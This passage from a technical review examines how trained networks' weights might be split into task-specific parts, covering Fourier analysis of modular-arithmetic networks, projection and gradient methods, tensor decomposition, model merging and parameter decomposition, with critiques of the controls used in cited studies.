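For the sum of squares, no basis worked well, not even one built on squared inputs. Products of ordinary and logarithmic waves raised the explained variance from 4% to 16%. The poor fit doesn't rule out a simple solution in the weights, because the method squares the size of each response, which mixes frequencies. Squaring a response that contains frequencies 5 and 12, for example, produces frequencies 7, 10, 17 and 24.

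In the three-task network, ordinary frequency 26 accounted for 0.20 of the sum-of-squares response, compared with 0.09 in the single-task network. The paper takes this as a sign that the sum of squares reuses addition's circuit. But frequency 26 was prominent in a separate addition network, and networks with different initial weights may learn different frequencies. The relevant comparison is with the addition head of the same three-task network, which the paper doesn't report. Reuse would also be hard to reconcile with the ablation in which removing addition's and multiplication's directions barely affected the sum of squares.

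No published work seems to have applied both sets of waves to the weights of a single three-task network. In the main study, Xu says the first two components of the training path establish "the basic Fourier representations", but presents no Fourier analysis and lists the link to Fourier circuits as an open problem.

A natural place to start would be the heads, using ordinary waves over the answers for addition and sum-of-squares, and logarithmic waves for multiplication. If each head relied on five frequencies, it would read about ten directions of the trunk's final vector, and three such sets could easily be orthogonal in 128 dimensions. In the shared embedding, one should fit all the waves together before removing any. Projecting out addition's ten waves alone would also remove about a tenth of the squared length of every multiplication wave, which would damage multiplication even in a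 network that kept the two operations completely separate.

### When nobody knows the solution

All this depends on knowing the mathematics of the task in advance. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* conjectures that standard networks can learn a modular polynomial if it amounts to relabelling each input, adding the relabelled inputs, and relabelling the sum. These are the cases where one can write down suitable waves. Furuta and colleagues' single-task network failed to generalise on a² + ab + b², which has no obvious form of this kind, and showed no clear pattern. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* acknowledges that the right functions for language or vision are unknown, and that finding them is the hard part.

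A negative result is also hard to interpret without that knowledge, since a flat spectrum can mean either that the weights have no simple structure or that the analyst chose the wrong waves. Furuta and colleagues concluded in 2024 that multiplication uses all frequencies. Two years later, Nguyen showed that four frequencies were enough.

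## Factorising with task labels

Someone who doesn't know the mathematics behind a task may still know which inputs, head or loss belong to it. A labelled method starts from the tasks, whereas SVD separates them only when they satisfy its constraints. The risk is that a method given two labels will usually return two parts, whether or not the network is divided that way.

### Projecting the weights onto a task's subspace

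The most direct method splits a weight matrix W using projections, and the split is exact if the tasks are orthogonal. For the read side, one collects the activations that enter W on task A's inputs, finds the k directions that hold most of their squared length, and uses the projector P onto those directions to form WP. This needs a task label on every input, so it only works for selected tasks. For parallel tasks, one labels the heads instead, finds the directions of W's output to which A's loss is sensitive, and uses the projector P onto those directions to form PW.

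Both versions always divide W into two parts, because W = WP + W(I − P) for every projector P, including a random one. In a layer of width 128, a random ten-dimensional subspace yields a "part" of W with about 8% of its squared norm. The part is evidence of task structure only if removing it harms the right task, and only that task, on inputs not used to choose P.

Testing on new inputs matters because a flexible method can separate meaningless labels. For example, we could take 80 linearly independent activation vectors from a single task, again at width 128, and randomly label half of them A and half B. Some matrix P then leaves every A vector unchanged and sends every B vector to zero. Subtracting WP from W removes the output on all the A vectors and preserves it on all the B vectors, which looks like perfect selectivity. This selectivity disappears on new vectors from the same task because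 the labels were random. In the arithmetic networks, one could choose the subspaces using half of the 9,409 pairs of numbers and run the ablation on the other half.

A second check compares the damage with that from removing random subspaces, which should have the same number of dimensions and remove a similar amount of activation. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies merged models, likewise matches the size of its control interventions to the real ones and reports how far each control overlaps with the directions under test. For parallel tasks, another good control is to shuffle the correct answers among the inputs, compute the subspace of this fake task, and see whether removing it is just as selective.

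The third check measures how much the tasks share. Suppose task A uses the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional input and task B uses the last two. The first column of W is then private to A, the third is private to B, and the middle one is shared, so adding WP_A to WP_B would count the middle column twice. If the middle column produces nearly all of the output for both tasks, the private columns exist but have little effect.

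The squared norm of each part is a poor measure of that importance. If the middle coordinate is typically ten times as large as the others, its column contributes a hundred times as much squared output as another column of the same norm. A better measure is each task's loss when the network runs with only the shared part, and then with only the private parts.

### Separating the gradients by task

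Deep in the trunk, a per-task loss is often the only label available. Each loss has its own gradient at the same weights, so one can keep the gradients separate even though the tasks share every weight. In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu tested how much this separation matters, using a network with a two-layer trunk of width 128 and four heads, for addition, subtraction, multiplication and the sum of squares, all modulo 97.

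Xu compared two sources of directions in the space of the trunk's 131,072 attention weights. One was the optimiser's updates, which combine all four losses, and the other was the gradient of a single operation's loss. For each source, Xu applied SVD to the vectors from 20 successive checkpoints and kept the top three directions.

To score a direction, Xu measured how much it changes the network's *centroids*. The centroid μₓ of an input x is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the starting vectors of the two input numbers. It has 256 entries and describes which changes to the input would raise that score. For a unit direction v in weight space,

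A(v) = average over x of ‖(μₓ(θ + εv) − μₓ(θ − εv)) / 2ε‖²,

where θ is the current weights, ε is 0.5% of the length of the attention weights, and the average runs over 1,024 pairs of numbers. The ratio is then

R(v) = A(v) / (median of A over 20 random directions).

A ratio of 1 means that v moves the centroids no more than a random direction does.

| Source of the directions | Single-task networks, peak ratio | Four-task network |
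|---|---|---|
| Optimiser updates | 3.5–9.0 | 0.1–0.9 |
| The operation's own gradients | 101–327 | 20–45 |

In the four-task network, the update directions moved the centroids less than random directions did. Xu attributes this to the four gradients partly cancelling, and to the optimiser's momentum, rescaling and weight decay. Splitting the gradients by task raised the ratio to between 20 and 45, although one passage gives 12 to 22 for multiplication.

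The paper also claims that the four-task network has stronger feature directions than a single-task network, but it compares the four-task network's gradient directions with the single-task network's *update* directions. When gradient directions are used for both, the single-task ratios are higher. This comparison is also uneven, because the saved copies were 200 steps apart in the four-task run and 25 steps apart in the others, and Xu found that averaging over a longer stretch of training lowers the ratio.

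Xu warns that the ratio is high partly by construction, since gradients and centroids are computed from the same Jacobians (the tables of derivatives linking each layer to the next). This effect can be large even with a single matrix. Let the score be g·(Wx), where W has 128 outputs. Its centroid is Wᵀg, and its gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ. A unit step along the gradient changes the centroid by a vector of length |g|. A random unit step changes it by a vector whose squared length averages |g|²/128. The ratio is therefore about 128 for any W, even if the network has learned nothing.

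Xu's measurements show the same thing on a smaller scale. In a network trained only on addition, the current gradient direction had a ratio of 20 before the first training step and 643 after grokking. Because the ratio was already 20 before training, only the increase reflects learning. Still, the contrast between gradients and updates in the four-task network shows that the combined update can hide directions to which each operation is sensitive.

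The ratio also doesn't measure whether the operations' directions are separate, because Xu tested each operation's directions only on that operation's own head. If all four operations were sensitive to one common direction, all four would score highly. A 4 × 4 table would settle this, with one operation's directions in each row and one head's centroid response in each column. Large values only on the diagonal would show that the directions are separate.

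The training experiments also don't show that networks need these particular directions. They used single-task networks, and in the cleaner version Xu filtered the gradient of the attention weights before it reached the optimiser. Ordinary addition networks grokked after an average of 3,358 steps over three runs. Removing the three gradient directions left this almost unchanged, at 3,300 steps. Keeping only those three made grokking 2.20 times as fast, but keeping three random directions, redrawn at every step, made it 2.36 times as fast.

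The random condition projects the gradient onto three random directions out of 131,072. The resulting vector has a cosine of only about 0.005 with the gradient, and AdamW then scales it up to a normal step size. The attention weights were therefore moving almost at random relative to their gradient. Most of the learning may have happened in the other weights, which trained normally. If so, we can't tell from this experiment which attention directions matter.

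The version that uses several saved copies needs the training history as well as labels, but a variant needs only the finished weights, a set of inputs and a labelled loss. Xu took the gradients of 512 separate examples from a single saved copy, subtracted their average and applied SVD. In a grokked addition network this gave a mean ratio of 431, compared with 174 for the 20-copy version. The variant could be applied to each operation of a multi-task network.

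### Stacking one matrix per task

Labels can also remove the ambiguity that makes a single matrix impossible to factorise uniquely. Suppose there is a separate matrix Wₜ for each task t, and all of them use the same r rank-one parts in different amounts:

Wₜ = c₁ₜ a₁b₁ᵀ + c₂ₜ a₂b₂ᵀ + … + cᵣₜ aᵣbᵣᵀ.

Here bᵢ is the direction that part i reads, aᵢ is the direction it writes, and cᵢₜ is how strongly task t uses it. Stacking the matrices gives a three-way array, or third-order tensor, whose third index is the task. Splitting this tensor into such parts is called canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) traces Joseph Kruskal's interest in the problem to psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits.

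Two matrices are enough to see how the task index helps. Take the earlier two-by-two example, in which one part writes (1, 0) and the other writes (1/2, √3/2), 60° away. SVD couldn't find these parts, because it insists on orthogonal directions. Now suppose task 1 uses both parts at strength 1, while task 2 uses the first at strength 1 and the second at strength 2. The matrices are

W₁ with rows (1.06, 0.35) and (0.61, −0.61),

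W₂ with rows (1.41, 0) and (1.22, −1.22).

The product W₂W₁⁻¹ has rows (1, 0.58) and (0, 2). It leaves (1, 0) unchanged, doubles (1/2, √3/2), and changes the direction of every vector not parallel to one of these. The two write directions are therefore its eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are the ratios of the strengths. Mixed parts could still reproduce W₁, but adjusting only their strengths would not then reproduce W₂.

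Kruskal's theorem covers the general case. The *k-rank* of a list of vectors is the largest number k such that *every* choice of k vectors from the list is linearly independent. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have k-rank 2, but adding (2, 0) lowers it to 1, because (2, 0) is a multiple of (1, 0). Let k_a, k_b and k_c be the k-ranks of the write directions, the read directions and the lists of strengths. As *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) states the theorem, if

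k_a + k_b + k_c ≥ 2r + 2,

then no smaller number of parts will do, and the r parts are unique apart from their order and how one divides each part's scale among its three vectors. In words, the parts must differ enough in what they read, what they write and which tasks use them.

A single matrix with two or more parts never meets this condition. Each list of strengths contains one number, so all the lists are multiples of one another and k_c is 1. Since k_a and k_b can't exceed r, the sum is at most 2r + 1, one short of what the theorem requires. Stacking copies of the same matrix doesn't help, because k_c stays at 1. If the read directions are linearly independent, and so are the write directions, the condition requires only that no two parts have proportional strengths across the tasks.

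Perfectly separated tasks can break this rule. If two parts serve only addition, both have strengths proportional to (1, 0, 0), so k_c is again 1. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that all three k-ranks must be at least 2 for the parts to be unique. Here the failure is harmless if the read and write directions are independent, because only parts of the same task can mix and the slices already contain the division into tasks.

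The number of tasks also limits how many parts the theorem can cover. At width 128, k_a and k_b are at most 128, and with three tasks k_c is at most 3, so r can be at most 128. With 20 tasks, r can be at most 137. The theorem therefore can't cover superposition of many more parts than dimensions unless there are many tasks. However, Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) proves uniqueness in some cases where the condition fails.

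Uniqueness doesn't guarantee that such parts exist. Three arbitrary 128 × 128 matrices contain 49,152 numbers, while 128 shared parts have only 32,896 adjustable numbers, so most sets of three matrices don't fit. The method can therefore fail, which is an advantage over projection because it makes a close fit with few parts evidence of shared structure. With only two tasks the counts are equal, so a good fit is much weaker evidence.

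The choice of decomposition also matters. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) stacks low-rank adapters for different tasks, applies CP decomposition, and then merges them by summing over the task index. *Compress then Merge* (2026) uses a Tucker decomposition, writing each matrix as UCₜVᵀ, where all tasks share U and V but each has its own unrestricted Cₜ. This finds the directions that the tasks use collectively, but it doesn't identify separate parts, because one can rotate U and V and compensate in every Cₜ. Kaushik and colleagues' comparison of many trained models has the same limitation, because it also leaves the model index uncompressed.

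Obtaining the slices is harder, because a jointly trained network has one matrix per layer rather than one per task. The projected matrices PₜW could serve as slices, but the way they divide W would depend on the projectors, so the decomposition couldn't independently confirm that division. Most work in this area avoids the problem by training a separate copy of the network on each task.

### Weight changes learned one task at a time

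Model merging starts from a pretrained network with weights θ₀ and fine-tunes one copy of it for each task. The *task vector* of task i is the change, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. In task arithmetic, the merged network has weights

θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T),

where α is a scaling factor. The tasks usually keep their own heads, but one set of trunk weights now has to serve all of them.

Merging would be perfect if the network had a property called weight disentanglement. Liu and colleagues' definition requires the merged network to behave as if it contained only τ_A on task A's inputs, and like the pretrained network on inputs that belong to no task. This must hold however the task vectors are scaled. The definition assumes selected tasks, because if every input belongs to every task, the network can't behave as if it contained only τ_A and also as if it contained only τ_B. For parallel tasks, one would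 have to state the condition separately for each head.

*Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2024) keeps each layer's change as a matrix, Δᵢ, and takes its SVD to get the task singular vectors. In a CLIP model fine-tuned on 20 image tasks, keeping only 3% of the components in each matrix lowered mean accuracy by 1.5%, so a few components carry most of each task. Xu's failure to compress arithmetic networks this way therefore does not generalise to all weight changes.

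To merge T tasks, Gargiulo and colleagues keep the top 1/T of each task's components. They make the write directions of these components the columns of a matrix U, and the read directions the columns of a matrix V. They then whiten U and V, replacing each with the nearest matrix whose columns are orthogonal, because directions from different tasks generally overlap. Finally, they multiply everything back together and add the result to θ₀. The accuracies below are for ViT-L-14, the largest CLIP model they tested.

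| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 64.7% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 84.9% | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Merged task singular vectors | 93.0% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| The last row relative to separate fine-tuned models | 97.0% | 94.4% | 92.5% |

So a single set of weights can hold 20 separately learned tasks with a fairly small loss of accuracy. The tasks needn't have been orthogonal to begin with, because whitening makes them orthogonal. If two tasks read directions 60° apart, whitening turns each by 15° so that they end up at right angles. Each task's update then responds to slightly the wrong direction, but the high accuracies show that this does little harm.

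Gargiulo and colleagues also define a score for interference,

‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁,

where U and V are the matrices before whitening, Σ holds the singular values, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute values of all entries. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that the score is zero when all the task subspaces are mutually orthogonal. It is also zero when the tasks are orthogonal on only one side, since either bracket can make the whole product vanish. Someone using the score to study task structure should therefore report the two brackets separately.

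### Overlap is not the same as conflict

The leading read directions of separately trained tasks can overlap well above chance even when their task vectors are nearly orthogonal. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, measured both in eight CLIP models fine-tuned on different image tasks. The flattened task vectors had a mean cosine of 0.083, but the top 16 read directions of each matrix had a mean overlap of 0.179 between tasks, compared with about 0.02 by chance.

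Xia's merging method removes from each task's change the part that lies in the other seven tasks' leading read directions. On average, each change keeps 77.8% of its norm, so roughly 40% of its squared norm lies in those directions. They span at most 112 of the 768 input dimensions of most of the matrices, so a random change would lose about 15% of its squared norm.

Xia ran a control to test whether it matters what the other tasks are. It removed the same 16 directions from every task, instead of giving each task its own list of directions to avoid. These 16 directions came from the sum of all the changes. Xia also repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-large, a language model, on eight language-understanding tasks.

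| | CLIP ViT-B/16, image tasks | RoBERTa-large, language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap of read subspaces | 0.179 | 0.142 |
| Score with task arithmetic | 75.2 | 59.7 |
| Score after removing 16 common directions | 86.5 | 63.3 |
| Score after removing the other tasks' directions | 89.5 | 31.4 |

For images, most of the improvement over task arithmetic does not require knowing which task uses which direction. Adding the labels gains three more points, but this is an upper estimate of their value because the labelled version removes up to 112 directions per task, while the control removes 16.

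For language, the labelled projection performs very badly, even though the overlap is slightly lower. Scaling explains part of the gap with task arithmetic, which used a factor of 0.2 while Xia's method used none. But task arithmetic still reached 39.8 without scaling. Xia acknowledges that two tasks that change the network along the same direction may be competing for it or may both need the same change. Overlap between weight changes can't distinguish these cases.

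Comparisons between merging methods also need some caution. With eight tasks on ViT-L/14, Xia reports 90.9% for the new method and 88.9% for merged task singular vectors, but Gargiulo and colleagues reported 93.0% for the latter, which is their own method. Task arithmetic also scores about six points lower in Xia's tests than in theirs, so the two sets of experiments evidently differ in more than the merging rule.

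Liu and colleagues try to prevent interference earlier, during fine-tuning. They add a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change to be orthogonal to one another, and report that this consistently improves task arithmetic. The penalty applies within one task's change, since the other tasks' changes may not exist yet, so it can't guarantee separation between tasks by itself. For example, if two tasks both changed a matrix by adding the identity, each change would have orthogonal columns, but the two changes would be identical. The proof that the penalty reduces interference must therefore rely on further assumptions about how the tasks' changes relate.

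### How weight changes inherit overlap from activations

The angle between two weight changes also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Increasing w₁ and increasing w₂ are orthogonal changes to the weights, but if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, increasing either weight by the same amount has the same effect on the neuron's output. This is the reverse of the case where tasks are separable in activations but entangled in weights.

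Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, instead measure weight changes by their effects on activations. For two small weight changes u and v, they find the shift in activations that each would cause on a given input, take the dot product of the two shifts, and average over inputs. For a single matrix with input x, this is the average of (ux)·(vx). *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) arrives at a similar data-weighted measure and notes that it reduces to the ordinary angle between weights only when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

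Zhang and colleagues then prove that if the features a task uses overlap in activation space, the weight changes that produce those features overlap too. They call this weight superposition. They measure the overlap of weight changes by the overlap of their effects on activations, which makes the result less surprising than it sounds. The ordinary angle between the weight changes could still be 90°.

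A second theorem limits what projection can do. Suppose two capabilities, each scaled to length 1, overlap with a cosine of γ, and a projection changes each by at most a fraction ε. The overlap that remains is then at least γ − (2ε + ε²). With γ = 0.5, removing the overlap completely means changing at least one capability by 22% or more. (The whitening example above, which also starts at 60°, changes both by 26%.)

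Zhang and colleagues take this as an argument against orthogonal decompositions. They propose using a sparse autoencoder instead, a small network that learns to rebuild each task vector from a few active features out of a large set. But their proof doesn't rely on the projection being orthogonal, so the same bound applies to anything that leaves both capabilities almost unchanged, including a sparse autoencoder. If two tasks require overlapping effects, no way of decomposing the weights will remove the overlap and keep both tasks intact.

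Their experiments also suggest that the sparse features contribute little. Their method averaged 68.5 when merging three tasks into the language model Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 67.7 for task arithmetic. In a smaller model, replacing the sparse autoencoder with a random projection lowered the average only from 31.6 to 31.0.

These measures depend on inputs, and *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) found that the same merged model can look clean or conflicted depending on the wording of the input. A twenty-fold contrast disappeared when prompts followed the format of the training data, but remained with a chat format that the model hadn't been trained on. An ablation of task-specific weights should therefore use more than one kind of input.

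### Why separate training supplies labels

Fine-tuning a separate copy of the network on each task also labels the weight changes by task. Only task A's loss and the optimiser acted on A's copy, so the whole change τ_A belongs to A, including any parts that A doesn't need. The label doesn't depend on where in the network a change falls, so it still applies when different tasks change the same entries. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this overlap occurs by construction in adapters, because each adapter attaches to the same matrices.

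Joint training leaves only one total change, which doesn't reveal what each task contributed to it.

Even training each task separately labels only the changes to the weights. *PACT* (2026) shows that part of a task's ability can stay in the pretrained weights, where the task vector doesn't capture it. Likewise, in the first row of the ViT-L-14 table, the pretrained model is already right on about two-thirds of the images. Subtracting a task vector returns the network to that accuracy rather than to chance.

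Separate training also can't provide task labels for Xu's network once it has been trained. Three copies, each trained on one operation, might learn different frequencies from the joint network, in which case their weight changes would correspond to different solutions. Fine-tuning the joint network on addition alone would produce a labelled change, but because the network already adds correctly almost every time, that change would mostly reflect the few remaining errors and the gradual loss of the other two operations.

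A more promising option is to record each task's contribution to the weights during joint training. AdamW divides a running average of the gradients by a running measure of their size. The average is a sum of contributions from the three losses, and AdamW divides all three by the same numbers, so every step can be split exactly by task. Adding up each task's share, and applying the same weight decay to these totals as to the weights, would express the final weights as one matrix per operation plus what remains of the initial values. For Xu's smallest model, this means storing a few extra lists of 315,427 numbers.

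These matrices could serve as the slices of a tensor, but they would only record which task's loss changed each weight, which may not be the task that uses it. The gradient for addition at any step depends on weights that training on multiplication has already changed, and an update that lowered the loss on addition may end up being used for both tasks. The labelled matrices would therefore need the same held-out ablations and random controls as a projected part.

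## Components that are needed on only some inputs

Inputs can help divide a network's weights even without task labels. If one part of a matrix matters only on some inputs and another part only on others, removing the unneeded part for each input leaves the output unchanged. Parameter decomposition searches for such parts using only the trained weights and unlabelled inputs.

### What the method requires of its components

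The components must sum to the original weights. Each should be simple, which mostly means low-rank, and as few as possible should be needed on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also requires that the unneeded components be removable on that input, partly or completely and in any combination.

Requiring each input to need as few components as possible selects one way to decompose a matrix, as orthogonality does in SVD. Take the earlier two-by-two matrix with rows (1.06, 0.35) and (0.61, −0.61), where task A's inputs lie along (1, 1) and task B's along (1, −1). Splitting the matrix by task gives two rank-one components, and each input needs only one of them. SVD also gives two, but their input directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every input needs both. Choosing the split that needs fewer components per input therefore separates the tasks without any labels.

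The components don't have to be orthogonal. In the earlier memory with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each key needs only one of the two parts. SVD can't return these two parts because their read directions aren't orthogonal.

A matrix can also have more components than its rank. A standard toy model of superposition compresses five features into two dimensions and then tries to recover them. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per feature, and only a few features are active at a time. When only the third feature is active, only the third column matters. The natural components are therefore the five columns, although the matrix has rank 2. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* points out that SVD can't recover these five components because it finds at most two. If the columns form a regular pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so the SVD is not unique. Whichever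 SVD is chosen, each of its parts reads at least four of the five features.

Unneeded components must be removable *in any combination*, which rules out fictitious divisions. Suppose a network uses a single weight, equal to 1, on each of 1,000 inputs. One could split that weight into a component of size 1 for each input and one more of size −999, which together sum to 1. Keeping only an input's own component gives exactly the right output, so each input appears to need just one. But reducing each of the other components by a random amount typically leaves the total off by a few hundred. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the same argument with a decomposition that memorises the network's output for each input.

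### From estimated effects to random removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component is a list of numbers as long as the list of all the network's weights. Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

- the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components;
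- the difference between the original output and the output when only the k most important components are present;
- the sum of λᵖ over the singular values λ of the components in use, with p below 1, which pushes their matrices towards low rank.

To find the k most important components, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output. These estimates can be poor because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose one component adds 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 2, so that the output is 1. Removing the first component lowers the output by 1, but the gradient estimate is a drop of 3.

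In the toy model of superposition, the method found a component for each feature that pointed in almost exactly the right direction. But the components were too short, by about 11% with five features in two dimensions and about 7% with 40 features in ten dimensions. The researchers suspect that the simplicity loss shrank them.

A second test used the compressed computation model, which has 50 neurons for 100 functions. Removing half of the components barely changed the output if the components needed for the current input were kept, but caused large errors if they weren't. Some components partly served a second function. This test is less conclusive than the first because Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the model relies on mixing through its residual connection, which makes its true mechanisms less certain.

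In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaced the full-length components with rank-one parts of individual matrices. This saves a great deal of memory and makes the simplicity loss unnecessary, though one then has to group the parts that belong together. It also replaced the gradient estimates with a trained predictor. For each component and input, the predictor gives a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the component by

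m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the component stays at full strength. If g is 0, it can take any strength from zero to full.

One loss again trains the components to sum to the weights. Two others compare the original output with the output after components are randomly removed, either from all matrices at once or from one matrix at a time. The last loss sums gᵖ over all components, which trains the predictor to label as many components removable as possible. This approach doesn't require choosing k, and it largely eliminates the shrinkage.

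| Toy model of superposition | Version | Mean cosine with the true column | Mean length relative to the true column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both versions divided the matrix that feeds the neurons in the compressed computation model into 100 components, one per function. Their results differed for the matrix that reads from the neurons. The attribution-based version again found about 100 components, while the stochastic version found 50 that were all needed together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the earlier result to a poor choice of k. But the stochastic version's result also depends on a setting, the weight on the importance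 loss. When the researchers set this weight too high, the second matrix again split into roughly one component per function. The reconstruction loss also rose, so a user could notice the error. Without that check, the setting would determine whether the matrix appeared to be divided.

### Worst-case removal

Random removals can miss harmful combinations. Suppose that, of 1,000 unneeded components, half raise a score by 0.01 each and half lower it by 0.01 each. Their effects cancel when all are present. Removing components at random typically leaves an error of about 0.09, but removing exactly the 500 that lower the score leaves an error of 5.

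*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced the adversarial version in April 2026. This version searches for such combinations by repeatedly adjusting the removals to make the output as wrong as possible, then trains the components to withstand them. The researchers found that without this step, a search could find removals that made a decomposed network's output worse than random.

The full loss has five terms. Two cover adversarial and random removals, and a third penalises importance as before. A fourth penalises components that are needed often, for reasons related to merged circuits. The last minimises the *remainder*, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The remainder counts as unneeded on every input, so the network must also work without it.

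| Version | Form of a component | How it decides what an input needs | What it repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | A full list of weights | Gradient estimates, keeping the top k | – |
| Stochastic | A rank-one part of one matrix | A trained predictor, with random removals | Memory use, dependence on k, shrinkage |
| Adversarial | A rank-one part of one matrix | A larger predictor, with random and worst-case removals | Harmful combinations that random removals miss |

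Even a correct decomposition can't be expected to resist such a search completely. In a network with circuits in superposition, inactive circuits add small errors that mostly cancel, like those of the 1,000 components above. A sufficiently precise search could always keep only the errors of one sign. In evaluation, the researchers therefore make the search use the same removal settings for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't tune them to the noise on each one.

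### A relative based on gradients

In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey introduced local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for components in gradients without removing anything. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes it, the method measures the difference between the network's output and a baseline output, and takes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. It then looks for low-rank directions in weight space, a few of which are enough to rebuild the gradient for any one input. The method needs a baseline because the difference between an output and itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

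Xu's variant that applied SVD to the gradients of 512 examples is similar, but SVD requires the directions to be orthogonal and doesn't limit how many of them each example uses. If two selected tasks use separate parts of the weights, their gradients use separate directions, and a method that looks for sparse combinations can find both without labels. This sparse method has the same weakness as the attribution-based version, because gradients describe how the output responds to small changes, whereas a circuit's importance depends on what happens when it is removed.

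### A decomposed language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The researchers gave the method 38,912 rank-one components for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the tables that turn words into vectors and back. At the end of training, 9,972 were still in use. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972, about 2%, for each token (a word or word fragment).

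Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so SVD would split them into as many as 18,432 parts. The decomposition uses fewer components than that, although it could have used more. The small number needed per token matters more. A useful control would be to train the same kind of predictor on the SVD parts and count how many are needed, which would show how much the learned directions contribute.

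The model's performance depends on what one removes. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
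| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss of 2.72 shows only that the components add up to nearly the right weights. The fairest single figure for the loss under sparse use is 2.94, a moderate increase of 0.23 over the original model, but the original model had already reached the same loss after 12% of its training.

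The predictor that marks the needed components has roughly 540 million weights, judging from its reported dimensions, or eight times as many as the language model. Unlike the language model, it also sees the tokens after the current one. A predictor this powerful could learn to choose components that happen to produce the right output, and the researchers warn that training directly on the outputs of the marked components alone would make near-perfect scores easy to get and uninformative. The removal tests are therefore the main evidence that the language model needs the marked components.

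Those tests have mixed results. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the longest searches made the model confidently wrong. All 128 text sequences in the test shared the same removal settings, so noise peculiar to individual inputs is a less likely explanation. Removing some sets of supposedly unneeded components evidently ruins the output, so anyone who wants to remove a task's components has to test that particular removal.

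In one of the paper's examples, the model has to predict the closing bracket of a short expression in angle brackets. Fourteen components were enough to predict it when all the others were removed completely, but the same 14 failed when the others were partially removed in an adversarial way. The 14 components therefore don't account for all of the weights involved in the prediction.

### Do the components correspond to tasks?

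Some components are quite specific. Removing two of them, one from each of the last two MLP blocks, lowered the probability of the closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.046 and shifted the model towards other closing symbols. Another component was needed mainly on the first character of emoticons. The researchers changed only the direction it writes, which made the model predict surprised faces. A conventional low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they picked this behaviour because so few components seemed to handle it, so the example shows that one component can serve one narrow behaviour but doesn't show how often this happens.

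Other components are needed on almost every token, including one in the second layer's query matrix (96.7% of tokens) and one in its key matrix (99.8%). Together they make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query component greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other query components had little effect. Many tasks presumably use this step, so these components are better thought of as operations than as tasks.

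The components also vary between training runs. When the researchers matched each rank-one component with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The average was 0.52 for the read vectors alone and 0.48 for the write vectors alone. These figures don't show that the runs divide the computation differently, because several components that are always needed together can be mixed without changing anything important. Testing for a different division would require comparing whole groups of components. Still, a single component from one run is weak evidence that a task has its own part of the weights.

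### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is a *transcoder*, a wide network trained to imitate an MLP block with only a few units active at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one block, while the units of a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers. In the standard comparison, the decomposition gave a lower loss than either type for the same number of active parts.

That comparison favours the decomposition, which was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce activations layer by layer. So *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also compares the two methods after training the transcoders on the final output. Each transcoder received either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations that contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows how much the loss rose when the replacements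 for all four MLP blocks ran together.

| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

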